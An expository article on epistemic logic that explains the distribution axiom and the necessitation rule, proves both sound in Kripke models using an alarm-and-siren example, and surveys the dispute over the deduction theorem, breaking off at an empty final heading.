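# The distribution axiom and the necessitation rule in the logic of knowledge

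## What is the knowledge operator, and what do the two principles say?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Its main tool is the knowledge operator, K, which turns a sentence φ into the sentence Kφ, "the agent knows that φ". On the standard account, an agent's information rules out some ways the world might be and leaves others open, and the agent knows that φ if φ is true in every possibility left open. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, give the example of someone walking through San Francisco in sunshine with no news from London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every possibility open to him, but in London it is sunny in some and rainy in others, so he knows the weather in San Francisco but not in London. Philosophers developed this account to study the concept of knowledge. Economists and computer scientists later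 adopted it, and the word "agent" came to cover more than people. Fagin and colleagues, for example, find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires.

The account includes two principles. The first, the distribution axiom, is that an agent who knows an implication and its antecedent also knows its consequent. The second, the rule of necessitation, is that an agent knows every logical truth. Together they lead to logical omniscience, which is knowledge of all logical truths and of everything that follows from what one knows. No human being has that knowledge. We need the exact form of the principles to see what they commit anyone to, and we need a language and a kind of model to state them exactly.

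### The language

The atoms of the language are the letters p, q, r and so on, which stand for plain facts such as "the alarm is on". Each atom is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ∧ψ ("φ and ψ"), φ→ψ ("if φ then ψ") and Kφ. The Greek letters stand for any formula, so a principle written with them is a pattern with infinitely many instances.

The position of K changes what a formula means. K¬q means that the agent knows the siren is silent, while ¬Kq means only that the agent does not know it is sounding, and it may have no idea either way. Kp∨K¬p (with ∨ for "or") means that the agent knows whether the alarm is on, while K(p∨¬p) means only that the agent knows the alarm is either on or off. K can also apply to formulas that already contain it, so KKp means that the agent knows that it knows that p. With several agents, each has its own K, marked by a subscript,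 but one agent is enough for the two principles.

The arrow in the distribution axiom is the material conditional, so φ→ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. Fagin and colleagues treat it as an abbreviation for ¬φ∨ψ. "If the alarm is on, the siren sounds" therefore counts as true whenever the alarm is off, whether or not the siren sounds. Many people find this odd at first. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis did too, as Goldblatt recounts in his history of the field, *Mathematical Modal Logic* (2005). Lewis objected in 1912 that on this reading a false proposition implies every proposition, and he proposed a strict conditional instead, which is true only if φ *cannot* be true while ψ is false.

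The oddity mostly goes away inside the knowledge operator. K(p→q) is true if the agent's information excludes every possibility in which the alarm is on and the siren is silent. This is Lewis's strict conditional again, with "the agent's information excludes it" in place of "it is impossible".

### Worlds and accessibility

Truth tables settle the value of ¬φ, φ∧ψ and φ→ψ from the values of their parts. They cannot settle Kφ. An agent may know one truth and not another, so the truth value of φ alone does not fix the truth value of Kφ. What does fix it is a model, which has three parts:

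- a non-empty set of worlds, each of them one way things might be;
- an accessibility relation, which links a world w to a world v if the agent's information at w does not rule out v (v is then *accessible* from w);
- a valuation, which lists the worlds where each atom is true.

The same atoms can be true in two different worlds, because the worlds accessible from each may differ. For example, the alarm may be on in both worlds, but the agent knows this in only one of them.

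Gabriel Uzquiano's textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* uses another description of accessibility, from the philosopher David Lewis, in which the accessible worlds are those that might, for all the agent knows, be the agent's own. This description is helpful, but it explains accessibility in terms of knowledge, so we cannot then use accessibility to define knowledge without circularity. Describing accessibility in terms of information avoids the circularity but leaves "information" unexplained.

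The truth clauses then run as follows.

- An atom is true at w if the valuation lists w for it.
- ¬φ is true at w if φ is not true at w.
- φ∧ψ is true at w if both φ and ψ are true at w.
- φ→ψ is true at w if φ is false at w or ψ is true at w.
- **Kφ is true at w if φ is true at every world accessible from w.**

Only the last clause involves any world besides w. It also implies that knowledge grows as the set of accessible worlds shrinks, so learning something means ruling out possibilities.

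### An alarm and a siren

Let p be "the alarm is on" and q be "the siren sounds". Each atom can be true or false, so there are four combinations and one world for each. Suppose the alarm is on and the siren is sounding, so w₁ is the actual world.

| World | p (alarm on) | q (siren sounds) | p→q | Accessible from w₁ if the agent knows only the rule | Accessible from w₁ if the agent also sees the alarm |
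|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (actual) | true | true | true | yes | yes |
| w₂ | true | false | false | no | no |
| w₃ | false | true | true | yes | no |
| w₄ | false | false | true | yes | no |

The first agent has read the manual, and so knows the rule p→q, but cannot hear the siren or see the control panel. The rule excludes only w₂. At w₁, the agent therefore knows p→q but does not know p or q. K(p→q) is true because p→q is true at all three accessible worlds. Kp is false because the alarm is off at w₃ and w₄, and Kq is false because the siren is silent at w₄.

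The model can also describe the agent's ignorance. The agent has the same information at w₁, w₃ and w₄, so the same three worlds are accessible from each. Kp is therefore false at all three, and K¬Kp is true at w₁, which means the agent knows that it does not know whether the alarm is on.

Now the agent walks up to the panel and sees that the alarm is on. That excludes w₃ and w₄ and leaves only w₁. Kp is now true, K(p→q) is still true, and Kq is now true too, although the agent has heard nothing. The model has no step in which the agent combines the information from the manual and the panel. Kq became true as soon as w₄ was excluded. None of the model's three parts bears on whether a real person standing at the panel would also have drawn the conclusion.

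### True here, true throughout, valid

There are three grades of truth in this setting, and necessitation makes no sense to anyone who runs them together.

A formula can be true at a particular world, as q is at w₁, or true throughout a model, meaning at every world in it. In the four-world model, p→q is not true throughout, because it fails at w₂. If we delete w₂, p→q is true at every remaining world. The agent then knows p→q at every world, however little information it has, because the model has no world where p→q fails. So choosing the set of worlds involves deciding what the agent takes for granted.

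The highest grade is validity. A formula is valid in a class of models if it is true at every world of every model in the class. In the class of all models, (p∧q)→p is valid, but p→q is not, because although it is true throughout the three-world model, it is not true at every world of the four-world model. Validity also depends on the class chosen. For instance, Kp→p is valid in the class of models where each world is accessible from itself, but not in the class of all models.

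### The two principles

The distribution axiom is the formula

K(φ→ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).

Many authors, including Fagin and colleagues, write the distribution axiom in the equivalent form (Kφ∧K(φ→ψ)) → Kψ. The name comes from the first form, in which K spreads from the whole conditional to its two halves. At the panel, the agent knows p→q and p, so it also knows q. Before walking to the panel, the agent knew p→q but not p, so the axiom held without giving the agent any knowledge about the siren.

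The agent has to *know* the implication; its truth is not enough. Suppose a visitor sees the alarm but has never read the manual and cannot hear the siren. The worlds accessible to the visitor from w₁ are w₁ and w₂. The visitor knows p, and p→q is in fact true, but the visitor does not know q. This is not a counterexample to the axiom, because K(p→q) is also false.

Necessitation is a rule and not a formula:

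if φ is a theorem, then Kφ is a theorem.

A theorem is a formula derivable from a system's axioms by its rules. The system here, called K, has as axioms all tautologies of propositional logic and every instance of the distribution axiom. Its rules are necessitation and modus ponens (from φ and φ→ψ, infer ψ). K is the weakest of the *normal* modal logics, which are the logics that contain these axioms and rules. Fagin and colleagues prove that K's theorems are exactly the formulas valid in the class of all models, so for K one can read "theorem" in the necessitation rule as "valid formula".

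Since (p∧q)→p is a theorem, K((p∧q)→p) is also a theorem by necessitation. Applying the rule again gives KK((p∧q)→p), and so on without end. The manual reader and the visitor know all of these theorems, as would an agent with no information about the building. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not license the formula φ→Kφ, by which the agent would know every truth.

Three further principles often appear beside these two.

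- The truth axiom, Kφ→φ: whatever the agent knows is true.
- Positive introspection, Kφ→KKφ: an agent who knows something knows that it knows it.
- Negative introspection, ¬Kφ→K¬Kφ: an agent who does not know something knows that it does not.

None of the three belongs to system K, and each depends on the properties of the accessibility relation. The truth axiom requires every world to be accessible from itself. Fagin and colleagues illustrate what can happen without this condition through a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. The son is drug-free in every world Fred considers possible, so if the son does take drugs, Fred "knows" a falsehood. Most people would say that Fred merely believes it, and the truth axiom is the usual way to distinguish knowledge from belief. Adding all three to system K gives the logic called S5.

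### Where the principles and the letter came from

Rules for reasoning about "knows" are much older than this notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) credits the English philosopher Ralph Strode with a general system of them in 1387. The two principles first appeared in modern form in a logic of provability, which Kurt Gödel published in 1933 in a note of about a page. As Goldblatt relates, Gödel used the symbol B for "it is provable that" (*beweisbar* in German). He adopted the axiom Bp→(B(p→q)→Bq) and the rule that Bα may be inferred from α. This is hardly an idealisation for provability. A proof of p and a proof of p→q can be joined and extended by one line to give a proof of q.

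The formal study of knowledge usually dates from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951. According to Goldblatt, von Wright's system M is equivalent to system K plus the truth axiom. In 1962, Jaakko Hintikka published *Knowledge and Belief*, the first book on the subject, which interpreted knowledge in terms of the possibilities compatible with it.

The models in their present form owe most to the American logician Saul Kripke, and many authors call them Kripke models. Kripke (1963), in *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I*, was writing about necessity, not knowledge. In his earlier treatment, every world was possible from every other. In the 1963 paper, he introduced a relation of one world being "possible relative to" another and showed that familiar axioms match simple properties of that relation. There is some dispute over who deserves credit for the idea. Goldblatt finds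 that several people reached it independently. He credits Hintikka as the first to explain the relation in terms of conceivable alternatives to a given state of affairs, and Kripke as the first to let arbitrary sets serve as the worlds.

The letter "K" now names three things: the operator, the distribution axiom and the logic. Keeping the bare letter for the operator and writing "distribution axiom" and "system K" for the other two avoids confusion. The operator's K stands for "know". The logic's K honours Kripke, according to Goldblatt and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*. The axiom probably got its letter from the logic. *Modal Logic* describes a code, due to the logician E. J. Lemmon, in which a system's name is K followed by the names of any added axioms, so K alone names the system whose only modal axiom is distribution. The same article calls that axiom the "Kripke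 schema", so the letter comes from Kripke's name either way. Kripke listed the distribution axiom as A3 in 1963, thirty years after Gödel had used it. Every system in Kripke's paper also contained the counterpart of the truth axiom, so system K was not among them.

Economists developed much the same models. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann described an agent's information by a partition, a division of the set of worlds into cells that do not overlap. The agent cannot tell which world in the current cell is actual. This version uses *events*, which are sets of worlds, instead of formulas. The agent knows an event at a world if that world's entire cell lies inside the event. For the manual reader the cells are {w₁, w₃, w₄} and {w₂}. The first cell lies inside the event that p→q is true, so at w₁ the agent knows the rule. It does not lie inside {w₁, w₃}, the event that the siren sounds,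 so at w₁ the agent does not know that the siren sounds. In this version, necessitation means that the agent always knows the event containing every world. Distribution means that an agent who knows e and knows the event "not e, or f" also knows f.

A partition amounts to an accessibility relation strict enough to make all the S5 principles hold, and the alarm example shows that this can be unrealistic. At w₂ the manual is wrong, because the alarm is on and the siren is silent. But w₂ has a cell to itself, so an agent there would *know* that the manual is wrong, which it couldn't learn from reading the manual. A more natural model makes all four worlds accessible from w₂ and leaves the rest unchanged. Negative introspection then fails at w₂. The agent does not know the rule, because the rule is false there, but it does not know that it lacks this knowledge, because w₁ is accessible and at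 w₁ it does know the rule. *Epistemic Logic* raises doubts about negative introspection based on such cases, in which people wrongly take themselves to know something, and notes that Hintikka rejected the principle too. Distribution and necessitation still hold however the accessibility relation is adjusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who uses Kripke models of any kind for knowledge has to accept the whole of system K.

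## Why does every possible-worlds model make both principles hold?

Both principles follow from the word "every" in the truth clause for K, which makes Kφ true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world accessible from w. For the distribution axiom, suppose K(φ → ψ) and Kφ are true at w. Then φ → ψ and φ are both true at every world accessible from w, so ψ is true at all of those worlds too, and Kψ is true at w.

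### Proving the distribution axiom

Let w be any world in any model, and suppose K(φ→ψ) and Kφ are both true at w. We need to show that Kψ is true at w too.

1. Let v be any world accessible from w.
2. φ→ψ is true at v, because K(φ→ψ) is true at w.
3. φ is true at v, because Kφ is true at w.
4. By the clause for →, line 2 means that φ is false at v or ψ is true at v.
5. Line 3 excludes the first option, so ψ is true at v.
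6. Since v could have been any accessible world, ψ is true at all of them, and Kψ is true at w.

The axiom could fail at w only if K(φ→ψ) and Kφ were true there and Kψ were false, which the proof rules out. The proof holds for any world w in any model, so the axiom is valid in the class of all models.

The step to line 6 is valid only because the proof assumes nothing about v except that it is accessible. In *Lecture Notes on Modal Propositional Logic*, Ludwig formally requires the name "v" to be new to the proof and shows the error that results from breaking this rule. If v was already chosen as a world where p is true, the same kind of reasoning "proves" that an agent who considers p possible knows p.

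The proof is shorter with sets. Write R(w) for the set of worlds accessible from w, and |φ| for the set of worlds where φ is true. Then Kφ is true at w exactly if R(w) lies inside |φ|. If the agent knows both φ and φ→ψ, R(w) lies inside |φ| and inside |φ→ψ|, and therefore inside their overlap. Every world in the overlap makes ψ true, so

R(w) ⊆ |φ| ∩ |φ→ψ| ⊆ |ψ|,

and Kψ is true at w. With the cell of a partition in place of R(w), this is also a proof for the economists' models.

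In the alarm example, where p is "the alarm is on" and q is "the siren sounds", the proof works by ruling out worlds. K(p→q) rules out w₂, and Kp rules out w₃ and w₄, which leaves only w₁, where q is true.

For Kq to be true, both of the silent worlds, w₂ and w₄, had to be ruled out. The manual ruled out w₂ and the panel ruled out w₄, so both were needed. The same reasoning applies to any φ and ψ. Suppose ψ is false at a world. If φ is true there, K(φ→ψ) excludes the world, and if φ is false there, Kφ excludes it.

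### Proving necessitation

Suppose φ is valid, so that it is true at every world of every model. Take any world w in any model. Every world accessible from w belongs to the same model, so φ is true at each of them, and Kφ is therefore true at w. Since this holds for every w in every model, Kφ is valid.

Fagin and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result for each individual model. If φ is true at every world in the model, so is Kφ. For example, p→q is true at every world in the alarm model without w₂, so K(p→q) is too. The proof requires φ to be true at every world, not just at w, so it doesn't support the formula φ→Kφ.

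The official necessitation rule applies to theorems, so we also need to show that every theorem of system K is valid. All tautologies are valid, and so is every instance of the distribution axiom. Modus ponens and necessitation yield only valid formulas when applied to valid formulas. Every line of a derivation is therefore valid, including the last line, which is the theorem. *Axiomatic Derivations*, another chapter of Uzquiano's textbook, states this result.

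Necessitation also holds within any narrower class of models, because the accessible worlds belong to the same model. In the class where every world is accessible from itself, Kp→p is valid, so K(Kp→p) is valid too. An agent in such a model knows that if it knows the alarm is on, then the alarm is on.

### What depends on the accessibility relation

Neither proof relies on any property of the accessibility relation. Both are valid even if the relation leaves out the actual world, runs in only one direction, or links no worlds at all. By contrast, the truth axiom and the two introspection principles each need their own assumption about accessibility.

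The truth axiom, Kφ→φ, requires the accessibility relation to be *reflexive*, meaning that every world is accessible from itself. If Kφ is true at w, then φ is true at every world accessible from w, but we can conclude that φ is true at w only if w is one of those worlds. Some readings of the operator rule out reflexivity. On the reading "it is obligatory that φ", which the modal logic textbook *Logic 2* considers, the accessible worlds are the ideal ones. People violate obligations, so the actual world need not be ideal, and the truth axiom fails. Distribution and necessitation still hold on this reading.

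Positive introspection is the principle Kφ→KKφ. Suppose Kφ is true at w. For KKφ to be true there, φ must be true at every world reachable from w in two steps. This follows if every such world is also accessible in one step, that is, if the relation is *transitive*.

Inexact observation can break this condition. Suppose someone judges a tree's height by eye and can be wrong by a metre either way. If the tree is 10 metres tall, the accessible heights (in whole metres) are 9, 10 and 11, so the observer knows that it is under 12. If it were 11 metres tall, the accessible heights would be 10, 11 and 12, and the observer would not know this. Since 11 is accessible from 10, the observer at 10 knows that the tree is under 12 metres but does not know that they know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Timothy Williamson uses slightly inexact observations like this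 to argue against positive introspection.

**Negative introspection, ¬Kφ→K¬Kφ.** If the agent at w does not know φ, there is an accessible world u where φ is false. For the agent to know that it does not know φ, every world accessible from w must have some accessible world where φ is false. If any two worlds accessible from w are accessible from each other, u is such a world for all of them. A relation with this property is called *Euclidean*. Negative introspection fails in the more natural model of the manual reader, in which all four worlds are accessible from w₂, because the relation there is not Euclidean. Both w₁ and w₂ are accessible from w₂, but w₂ is not accessible from w₁.

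The table adds two more principles that Fagin and colleagues and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both discuss.

| Principle | Form | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution axiom | K(φ→ψ)→(Kφ→Kψ) | none |
| Necessitation | from φ, infer Kφ | none |
| Consistency | ¬K(φ∧¬φ) | serial: from every world, at least one world is accessible |
| Truth axiom | Kφ→φ | reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
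| Positive introspection | Kφ→KKφ | transitive: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
| What is true is known to be possible | φ→K¬K¬φ | symmetric: if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ→K¬Kφ | Euclidean: if v and u are accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |

A relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is also symmetric and transitive, so positive introspection follows from the other S5 principles.

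For axioms that correspond to a condition on the accessibility relation, the axiom and the condition are equivalent only at the level of *frames*. A frame consists of a model's worlds and accessibility relation, without its valuation. An axiom is valid in a frame if all its instances are true at every world under every valuation. The truth axiom, Kp→p, is valid in exactly the reflexive frames. If some world w is not accessible from itself, a valuation that makes p false at w and true everywhere else makes Kp true at w, so Kp→p fails there.

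An axiom can hold at every world in a model just because of the model's valuation. Fagin and colleagues give an example with two worlds, s and t. The only atom, p, is true at both, and t is the only world accessible from either. The two worlds therefore agree on every formula, so the truth axiom holds at s: whatever the agent knows there is true there, even though s is not accessible from itself. If we change the valuation to make p false at s, the truth axiom fails. The distribution axiom holds on every frame under every valuation.

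*Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives each agent or "cognitive stance" its own accessibility relation. The distribution axiom holds without any constraint on that relation, but a further axiom, C, is safe only if every established truth at a world is still true at the worlds accessible from that world. The paper therefore defines accessibility to guarantee this.

### Why nothing else holds in every model

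Every possible-worlds model obeys the two principles. Fagin and colleagues' completeness proof shows that every formula valid in all such models is a theorem of system K, so no further principles are needed to derive what the models have in common. The proof also shows what each principle contributes.

The proof builds one very large model, the *canonical model*. Its worlds are sets of formulas, each as large as it can be without becoming inconsistent in system K. A world v is accessible from w if v contains every formula φ for which w contains Kφ. The main task is to show that a formula is true at a world exactly when the world contains it.

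The hard case is Kψ. Suppose ψ is true at every world accessible from w. Then ψ must follow, in system K, from finitely many formulas φ₁, …, φₙ that the agent knows at w, because otherwise some accessible world would contain ¬ψ. In other words, φ₁→(φ₂→…→(φₙ→ψ)) is a theorem. Necessitation puts K in front of this theorem. Distribution then moves K inwards past each arrow, which gives

Kφ₁→(Kφ₂→…→(Kφₙ→Kψ)).

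Since w contains Kφ₁, …, Kφₙ, it must also contain Kψ.

If a formula is not a theorem, its negation is consistent, so some world in the canonical model contains the negation, and the formula is false there. A formula valid in all models must therefore be a theorem.

### Three assumptions behind the proofs

The proofs need no property of accessibility, but they do rely on three features of the way the models treat knowledge.

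The first is that K means "at *every* accessible world". If it meant "at some accessible world", the distribution axiom would fail. Suppose an agent can hear that the siren is silent but has neither read the manual nor seen the panel, so that w₂ and w₄ are accessible. The alarm is on at w₂, and p→q is true at w₄, so p and p→q are each true at some accessible world, but q is true at neither world.

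The second assumption is that the set of accessible worlds can depend on the world but not on the formula. The distribution proof needs this, because lines 2 and 3 are about the same world v and the conclusion in line 6 is about the same set of worlds. Suppose instead that knowing p and knowing p→q each required excluding errors only within {w₁}, while knowing q required excluding them within {w₁, w₄}. The agent would then know p and p→q but not q. Necessitation does not need this assumption, because a valid formula is true throughout any set of worlds.

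The third assumption is that classical logic holds at every accessible world. Ludwig points out that the clauses for "not", "and" and "if" are the ordinary truth tables, applied at one world at a time. The step in line 5 from φ being true to φ not being false depends on this assumption. If φ could be both true and false at v, φ→ψ could be true there without ψ being true. Necessitation also depends on it, because the rule holds only if every valid formula is true at every accessible world. Many logics of imperfect reasoners drop one of these three assumptions.

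### What the two principles do not guarantee

The converse of the distribution axiom, (Kφ→Kψ)→K(φ→ψ), is not valid. The agent who hears only the silence is a counterexample. It does not know that the alarm is on, because the alarm is off at w₄, so Kp is false and Kp→Kq is true. But the agent does not know p→q, because the alarm is on without the siren at w₂, which is also accessible. Kp→Kq is true whenever the agent does not know p, even if it does not know how alarms and sirens are connected. Ludwig's countermodel has the same structure, with one accessible world where p is true and q is false and another where p is false.

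K also does not distribute over "or". The formula K(φ∨ψ)→(Kφ∨Kψ) can fail because φ∨ψ can be true at every accessible world even if φ is false at some of them and ψ is false at others. Similarly, if some guests came only by car and the rest only by train, then every guest came by car or by train, but they did not all come by car or all come by train.

The manual reader shows that K does not distribute over ∨. This agent knows p→q, which is equivalent to ¬p∨q (the alarm is off or the siren sounds), but knows neither that the alarm is off nor that the siren sounds. K distributes over → but not over ∨, even though → is definable from ∨, because the distribution axiom takes us from K(¬φ∨ψ) only to ¬Kφ∨Kψ. Distributing over ∨ would give K¬φ∨Kψ, which is stronger because knowing that φ is false is more than not knowing that it is true.

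The principles do not guarantee that what an agent knows is consistent. Suppose the agent has read the manual and seen that the alarm is on, but a faulty sensor indicates that the siren is silent. If all three count as information, they exclude all four worlds. Kφ is then true for every φ, including p∧¬p, because no accessible world remains where φ could be false. Ludwig gives a more natural case from the logic of time, where the operator means "it will always be the case that" and the accessible worlds are later moments. If time has a last moment, everything "will always be the case" at that moment, because there is no later moment at which it could fail.

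Both principles hold at a world from which no world is accessible. Kψ is true there for every ψ, so the agent "knows" every formula. The distribution axiom is therefore true, and necessitation cannot fail. Adding the truth axiom excludes such worlds, because the accessibility relation is then reflexive and every world is accessible from itself. The faulty sensor's report would then not count as something the agent knows, because it is false at the actual world.

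## If valid formulas are known, why are not all truths known?

Necessitation applies only to theorems. Textbooks often print it as "from φ, infer Kφ", which can be misread as the formula φ→Kφ, meaning that the agent knows φ whenever φ is true. That formula is not valid. In the alarm example, the siren sounds at w₁ but the manual reader does not know it, so q→Kq is false there. Necessitation still holds, because q is not a theorem.

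Very few models make every instance of φ→Kφ true. Suppose a world w has access to a different world v. If a valuation makes p true only at w, then Kp is false at w, and so is p→Kp. φ→Kφ is therefore valid only in frames where no world has access to any other world. If we add the truth axiom, each world has access to exactly itself, so Kφ always has the same truth value as φ. For this reason, Fitting (1989) warns in *Modal Logics* that taking φ→Kφ as an axiom would trivialise the logic.

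Inferring the formula from the rule is a mistake even in propositional logic. The atom p is not a theorem, so the statement "if p is a theorem, then q is a theorem" is trivially true, but p→q is not a theorem. *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?* (Hakli and Negri, 2010) takes this example from the logician J. Jay Zeman's 1973 criticism of a colleague.

### Truth at a world and truth throughout a model

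Modus ponens preserves truth at each world. If φ and φ→ψ are true at w, then so is ψ, whatever is true at other worlds. Necessitation is different, since its proof needed φ to be true at every world of the model, not just at w. Wen (2020), in *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic*, counts treating the two rules alike as one of four common mistakes.

Two notions of consequence correspond to this difference.

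- ψ is a *local* consequence of some premises if ψ is true at every world, in any model, where all the premises are true.
- ψ is a *global* consequence of some premises if ψ is true throughout every model in which all the premises are true throughout.

Kq is a global consequence of q, because an agent knows whatever is true throughout a model. It is not a local consequence, because q is true at w₁ but the manual reader does not know q there. Local consequence is the standard notion in modal logic, and logicians have studied global consequence much less, according to *Modal Logic via Global Consequence* (2019).

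Without premises, the two notions coincide, since both then require ψ to be true at every world of every model. A system that only proves theorems can therefore use both modus ponens and necessitation without trouble, but problems arise when derivations can include assumptions. Using terms from the British logician Timothy Smiley, Humberstone (2006), in *Extensions of Intuitionistic Logic Without the Deduction Theorem*, distinguishes a *rule of inference*, which applies to any formula, including one that depends on assumptions, from a *rule of proof*, which applies only to theorems. Modus ponens is a rule of inference, and necessitation, as system K needs it, is a rule of proof.

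First-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", places the same restriction on universal generalisation, the rule that leads from A(x) to ∀xA(x), "everything is A". If we have proved x+0=x without assuming anything about x, we may conclude that it holds for every number, but we may not conclude that every number is even just because we have assumed that x is. Hakli and Negri point out that without this restriction "something is A" would imply "everything is A". Given that some number is even, we could call it x and generalise to all numbers. The parallel is close because K also generalises, over accessible worlds. The assumption that the siren sounds is about one world, just as the assumption that x is even is about one number.

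### The dispute over the deduction theorem

The usual way to prove a conditional is to assume its antecedent and derive its consequent. The *deduction theorem* justifies this method. It states that, for any set of assumptions Γ, if ψ is derivable from Γ together with φ, then φ→ψ is derivable from Γ alone. Jacques Herbrand proved a version of it for propositional and first-order logic in his doctoral thesis of 1929–30.

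Fagin and colleagues warn readers that the theorem fails for the logic of knowledge. They count ψ as provable from φ if there is a sequence of lines ending in ψ, each of which is an axiom, φ itself, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. This definition allows a derivation of two lines:

1. φ (assumption)
2. Kφ (from line 1 by necessitation)

By the deduction theorem, φ→Kφ would then be a theorem, which it is not. Fagin and colleagues conclude that the deduction theorem fails and that necessitation is essentially the cause. Yet Brian Chellas's standard textbook *Modal Logic* (1980) states that the deduction theorem holds and leaves the proof as an exercise.

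Hakli and Negri accept that the two-line derivation is correct under that definition. Their objection is to the definition, which treats an assumption as if it were one more axiom. They propose that a formula is derivable from Γ if at least one of the following holds:

- it belongs to Γ;
- it is an axiom;
- it follows by modus ponens from formulas derivable from Γ;
- it has the form Kχ, and χ is derivable *without any assumptions*.

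The second line of the derivation above is no longer allowed, because φ is an assumption. Hakli and Negri also use a sequent calculus, a different kind of proof system, to show that no other derivation leads from p to Kp.

With this definition, they can prove the deduction theorem in its usual form. The proof is by induction on the derivation of ψ from Γ and φ, so we can assume the theorem holds for all shorter derivations. There are four cases.

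1. ψ is φ itself. Then φ→ψ is the tautology φ→φ.
2. ψ is an axiom or belongs to Γ. Then ψ is derivable from Γ without φ, and modus ponens with the tautology ψ→(φ→ψ) gives φ→ψ.
3. The last step is modus ponens, from χ and χ→ψ. Since the theorem holds for shorter derivations, φ→χ and φ→(χ→ψ) are derivable from Γ, and φ→ψ follows by propositional logic.
4. The last step is necessitation, so ψ is Kχ. Then χ is derivable without assumptions, and Kχ is derivable from Γ without φ. Modus ponens with the tautology Kχ→(φ→Kχ) gives φ→Kχ.

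The restriction on necessitation matters only in case 4. If χ could depend on φ, the induction would give us φ→χ, but we need φ→Kχ. When φ is the only assumption, φ→χ is a theorem, but necessitation and distribution yield only Kφ→Kχ from it. To conclude Kχ from that formula, we would need the agent to know φ, and we have assumed only that φ is true.

The two sides are proving results about different relations, and both are right. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1992), in *What is an inference rule?*, had already separated "validity inference", which leads from valid formulas to valid formulas, from "truth inference", which leads from truths to truths. Hakli and Negri argue that derivation from assumptions should follow truth, because we expect deductive reasoning to take us from true premises to true conclusions. For knowledge this seems the better choice, because someone who supposes that the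 siren is sounding, to see what follows, is not supposing that anybody has heard it. Saying that the deduction theorem fails for global consequence would be less misleading than saying that it fails for epistemic logic.

The dispute stems partly from older axiom systems, which logicians designed to generate theorems. *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* (2023) traces "historical confusions" about the deduction theorem to the use of these systems for derivations from assumptions. The logic in that paper is based on intuitionistic logic, which is weaker than classical logic. Because φ→□φ (with □ in place of K) is a theorem of the paper's logic, restricting necessitation makes no difference to what is derivable.

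In system K the restriction has a drawback. *Ruitenburg's Theorem Mechanized and Contextualized* (2024) points out that local consequence has the deduction theorem but does not allow us to replace a formula with one that is equivalent to it under the assumptions. Global consequence allows the replacement but lacks the theorem. Replacement fails for local consequence in the case of the visitor, who knows that the alarm is on (p) but not that the siren sounds (q). At w₁ both p and q are true, so p↔q is true, but Kp is true and Kq is false. If p↔q were true throughout the model, the visitor could not know one without the other.

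### Other repairs and what they cost

Alexander Chagrov and Michael Zakharyaschev, in their 1997 textbook *Modal Logic*, leave necessitation unrestricted and change the deduction theorem. Hakli and Negri give their version for system K. Suppose a derivation of ψ from Γ and φ applies necessitation m times to formulas that depend on φ. Then Γ yields

(φ ∧ Kφ ∧ KKφ ∧ … ∧ Kᵐφ) → ψ,

where Kᵐ stands for m knowledge operators in a row. The two-line derivation uses necessitation once, so the theorem gives (φ∧Kφ)→Kφ, which is a harmless tautology.

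This keeps the familiar definition of a derivation, but we have to count uses of necessitation, and the resulting conditional may be much weaker than the one we wanted. The form of the deduction theorem also varies with the logic. In S4, which adds the truth axiom and positive introspection to system K, Kφ implies every formula in the long antecedent, so Kφ→ψ is enough. *Interpolation in Non-Classical Logics* (2025) lists the global consequence relation of S4 among those with a deduction theorem of one fixed form. Wen's more serious objection is that derivations of this kind do not match valid inference, because we can derive Kp from p although p may be true where Kp is false.

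Fitting instead divides the premises into two sets. Global premises hold at every world of the model, and local premises hold at the world under discussion. A conclusion follows if, in every model where the global premises are true at every world, it is true at every world where the local premises are true. Hakli and Negri quote a 2007 handbook chapter in which Fitting explains why he wants both kinds. If we add "it is raining" to our premises, we don't want to derive that it is necessarily raining. But if we add the truth axiom to system K, we do want necessitation to apply to the axiom's instances.

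In the 2007 version, a derivation has a global part, which may use necessitation but no local premises, followed by a local part, which may use local premises but not necessitation. Fitting's 1989 paper gives the wrong order for axiomatic derivations. It allows local premises only before the first use of necessitation, which would let us derive Kp from p.

Suppose the rule p→q is a global premise and p is a local one. Then K(p→q) follows from the global premise, and q follows from the two premises together. Kp and Kq are not derivable, which is the right result for an agent who knows the rule but has not observed that p is true.

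Fitting's scheme complicates the consequence relation, which has three terms instead of two, and splits the deduction theorem into two parts. A local premise φ moves into the antecedent of a conditional in the ordinary way. A global premise φ is equivalent to the infinite set of local premises φ, Kφ, KKφ and so on, which explains the long antecedent in Chagrov and Zakharyaschev's theorem. Wen reports that few others have adopted the scheme, because it is considered too unusual.

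The most popular definition, according to Wen, avoids derivations from assumptions by counting ψ as derivable from φ₁, …, φₙ if and only if (φ₁∧…∧φₙ)→ψ is a theorem. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025), which presents a computer-checked library of modal logics, uses the deduction theorem to make the same reduction, so that its proofs don't have to carry a list of hypotheses. But Wen objects that adopting the reduction as a definition makes the deduction theorem true but useless. We can no longer prove φ→ψ by assuming φ and deriving ψ, because "ψ is derivable from φ" just means that φ→ψ is a theorem.

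Hakli and Negri credit Craig Smoryński with another option, which is to drop necessitation and add Kφ as an axiom for every axiom φ. Modus ponens is then the only rule, but the system needs infinitely many further axioms. Wen proves that this system, the popular definition and Hakli and Negri's restricted rule all produce the same consequence relation. We can therefore choose among the three for convenience, and Hakli and Negri's rule has the advantage that we can still reason from assumptions.

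### Adding facts to a model

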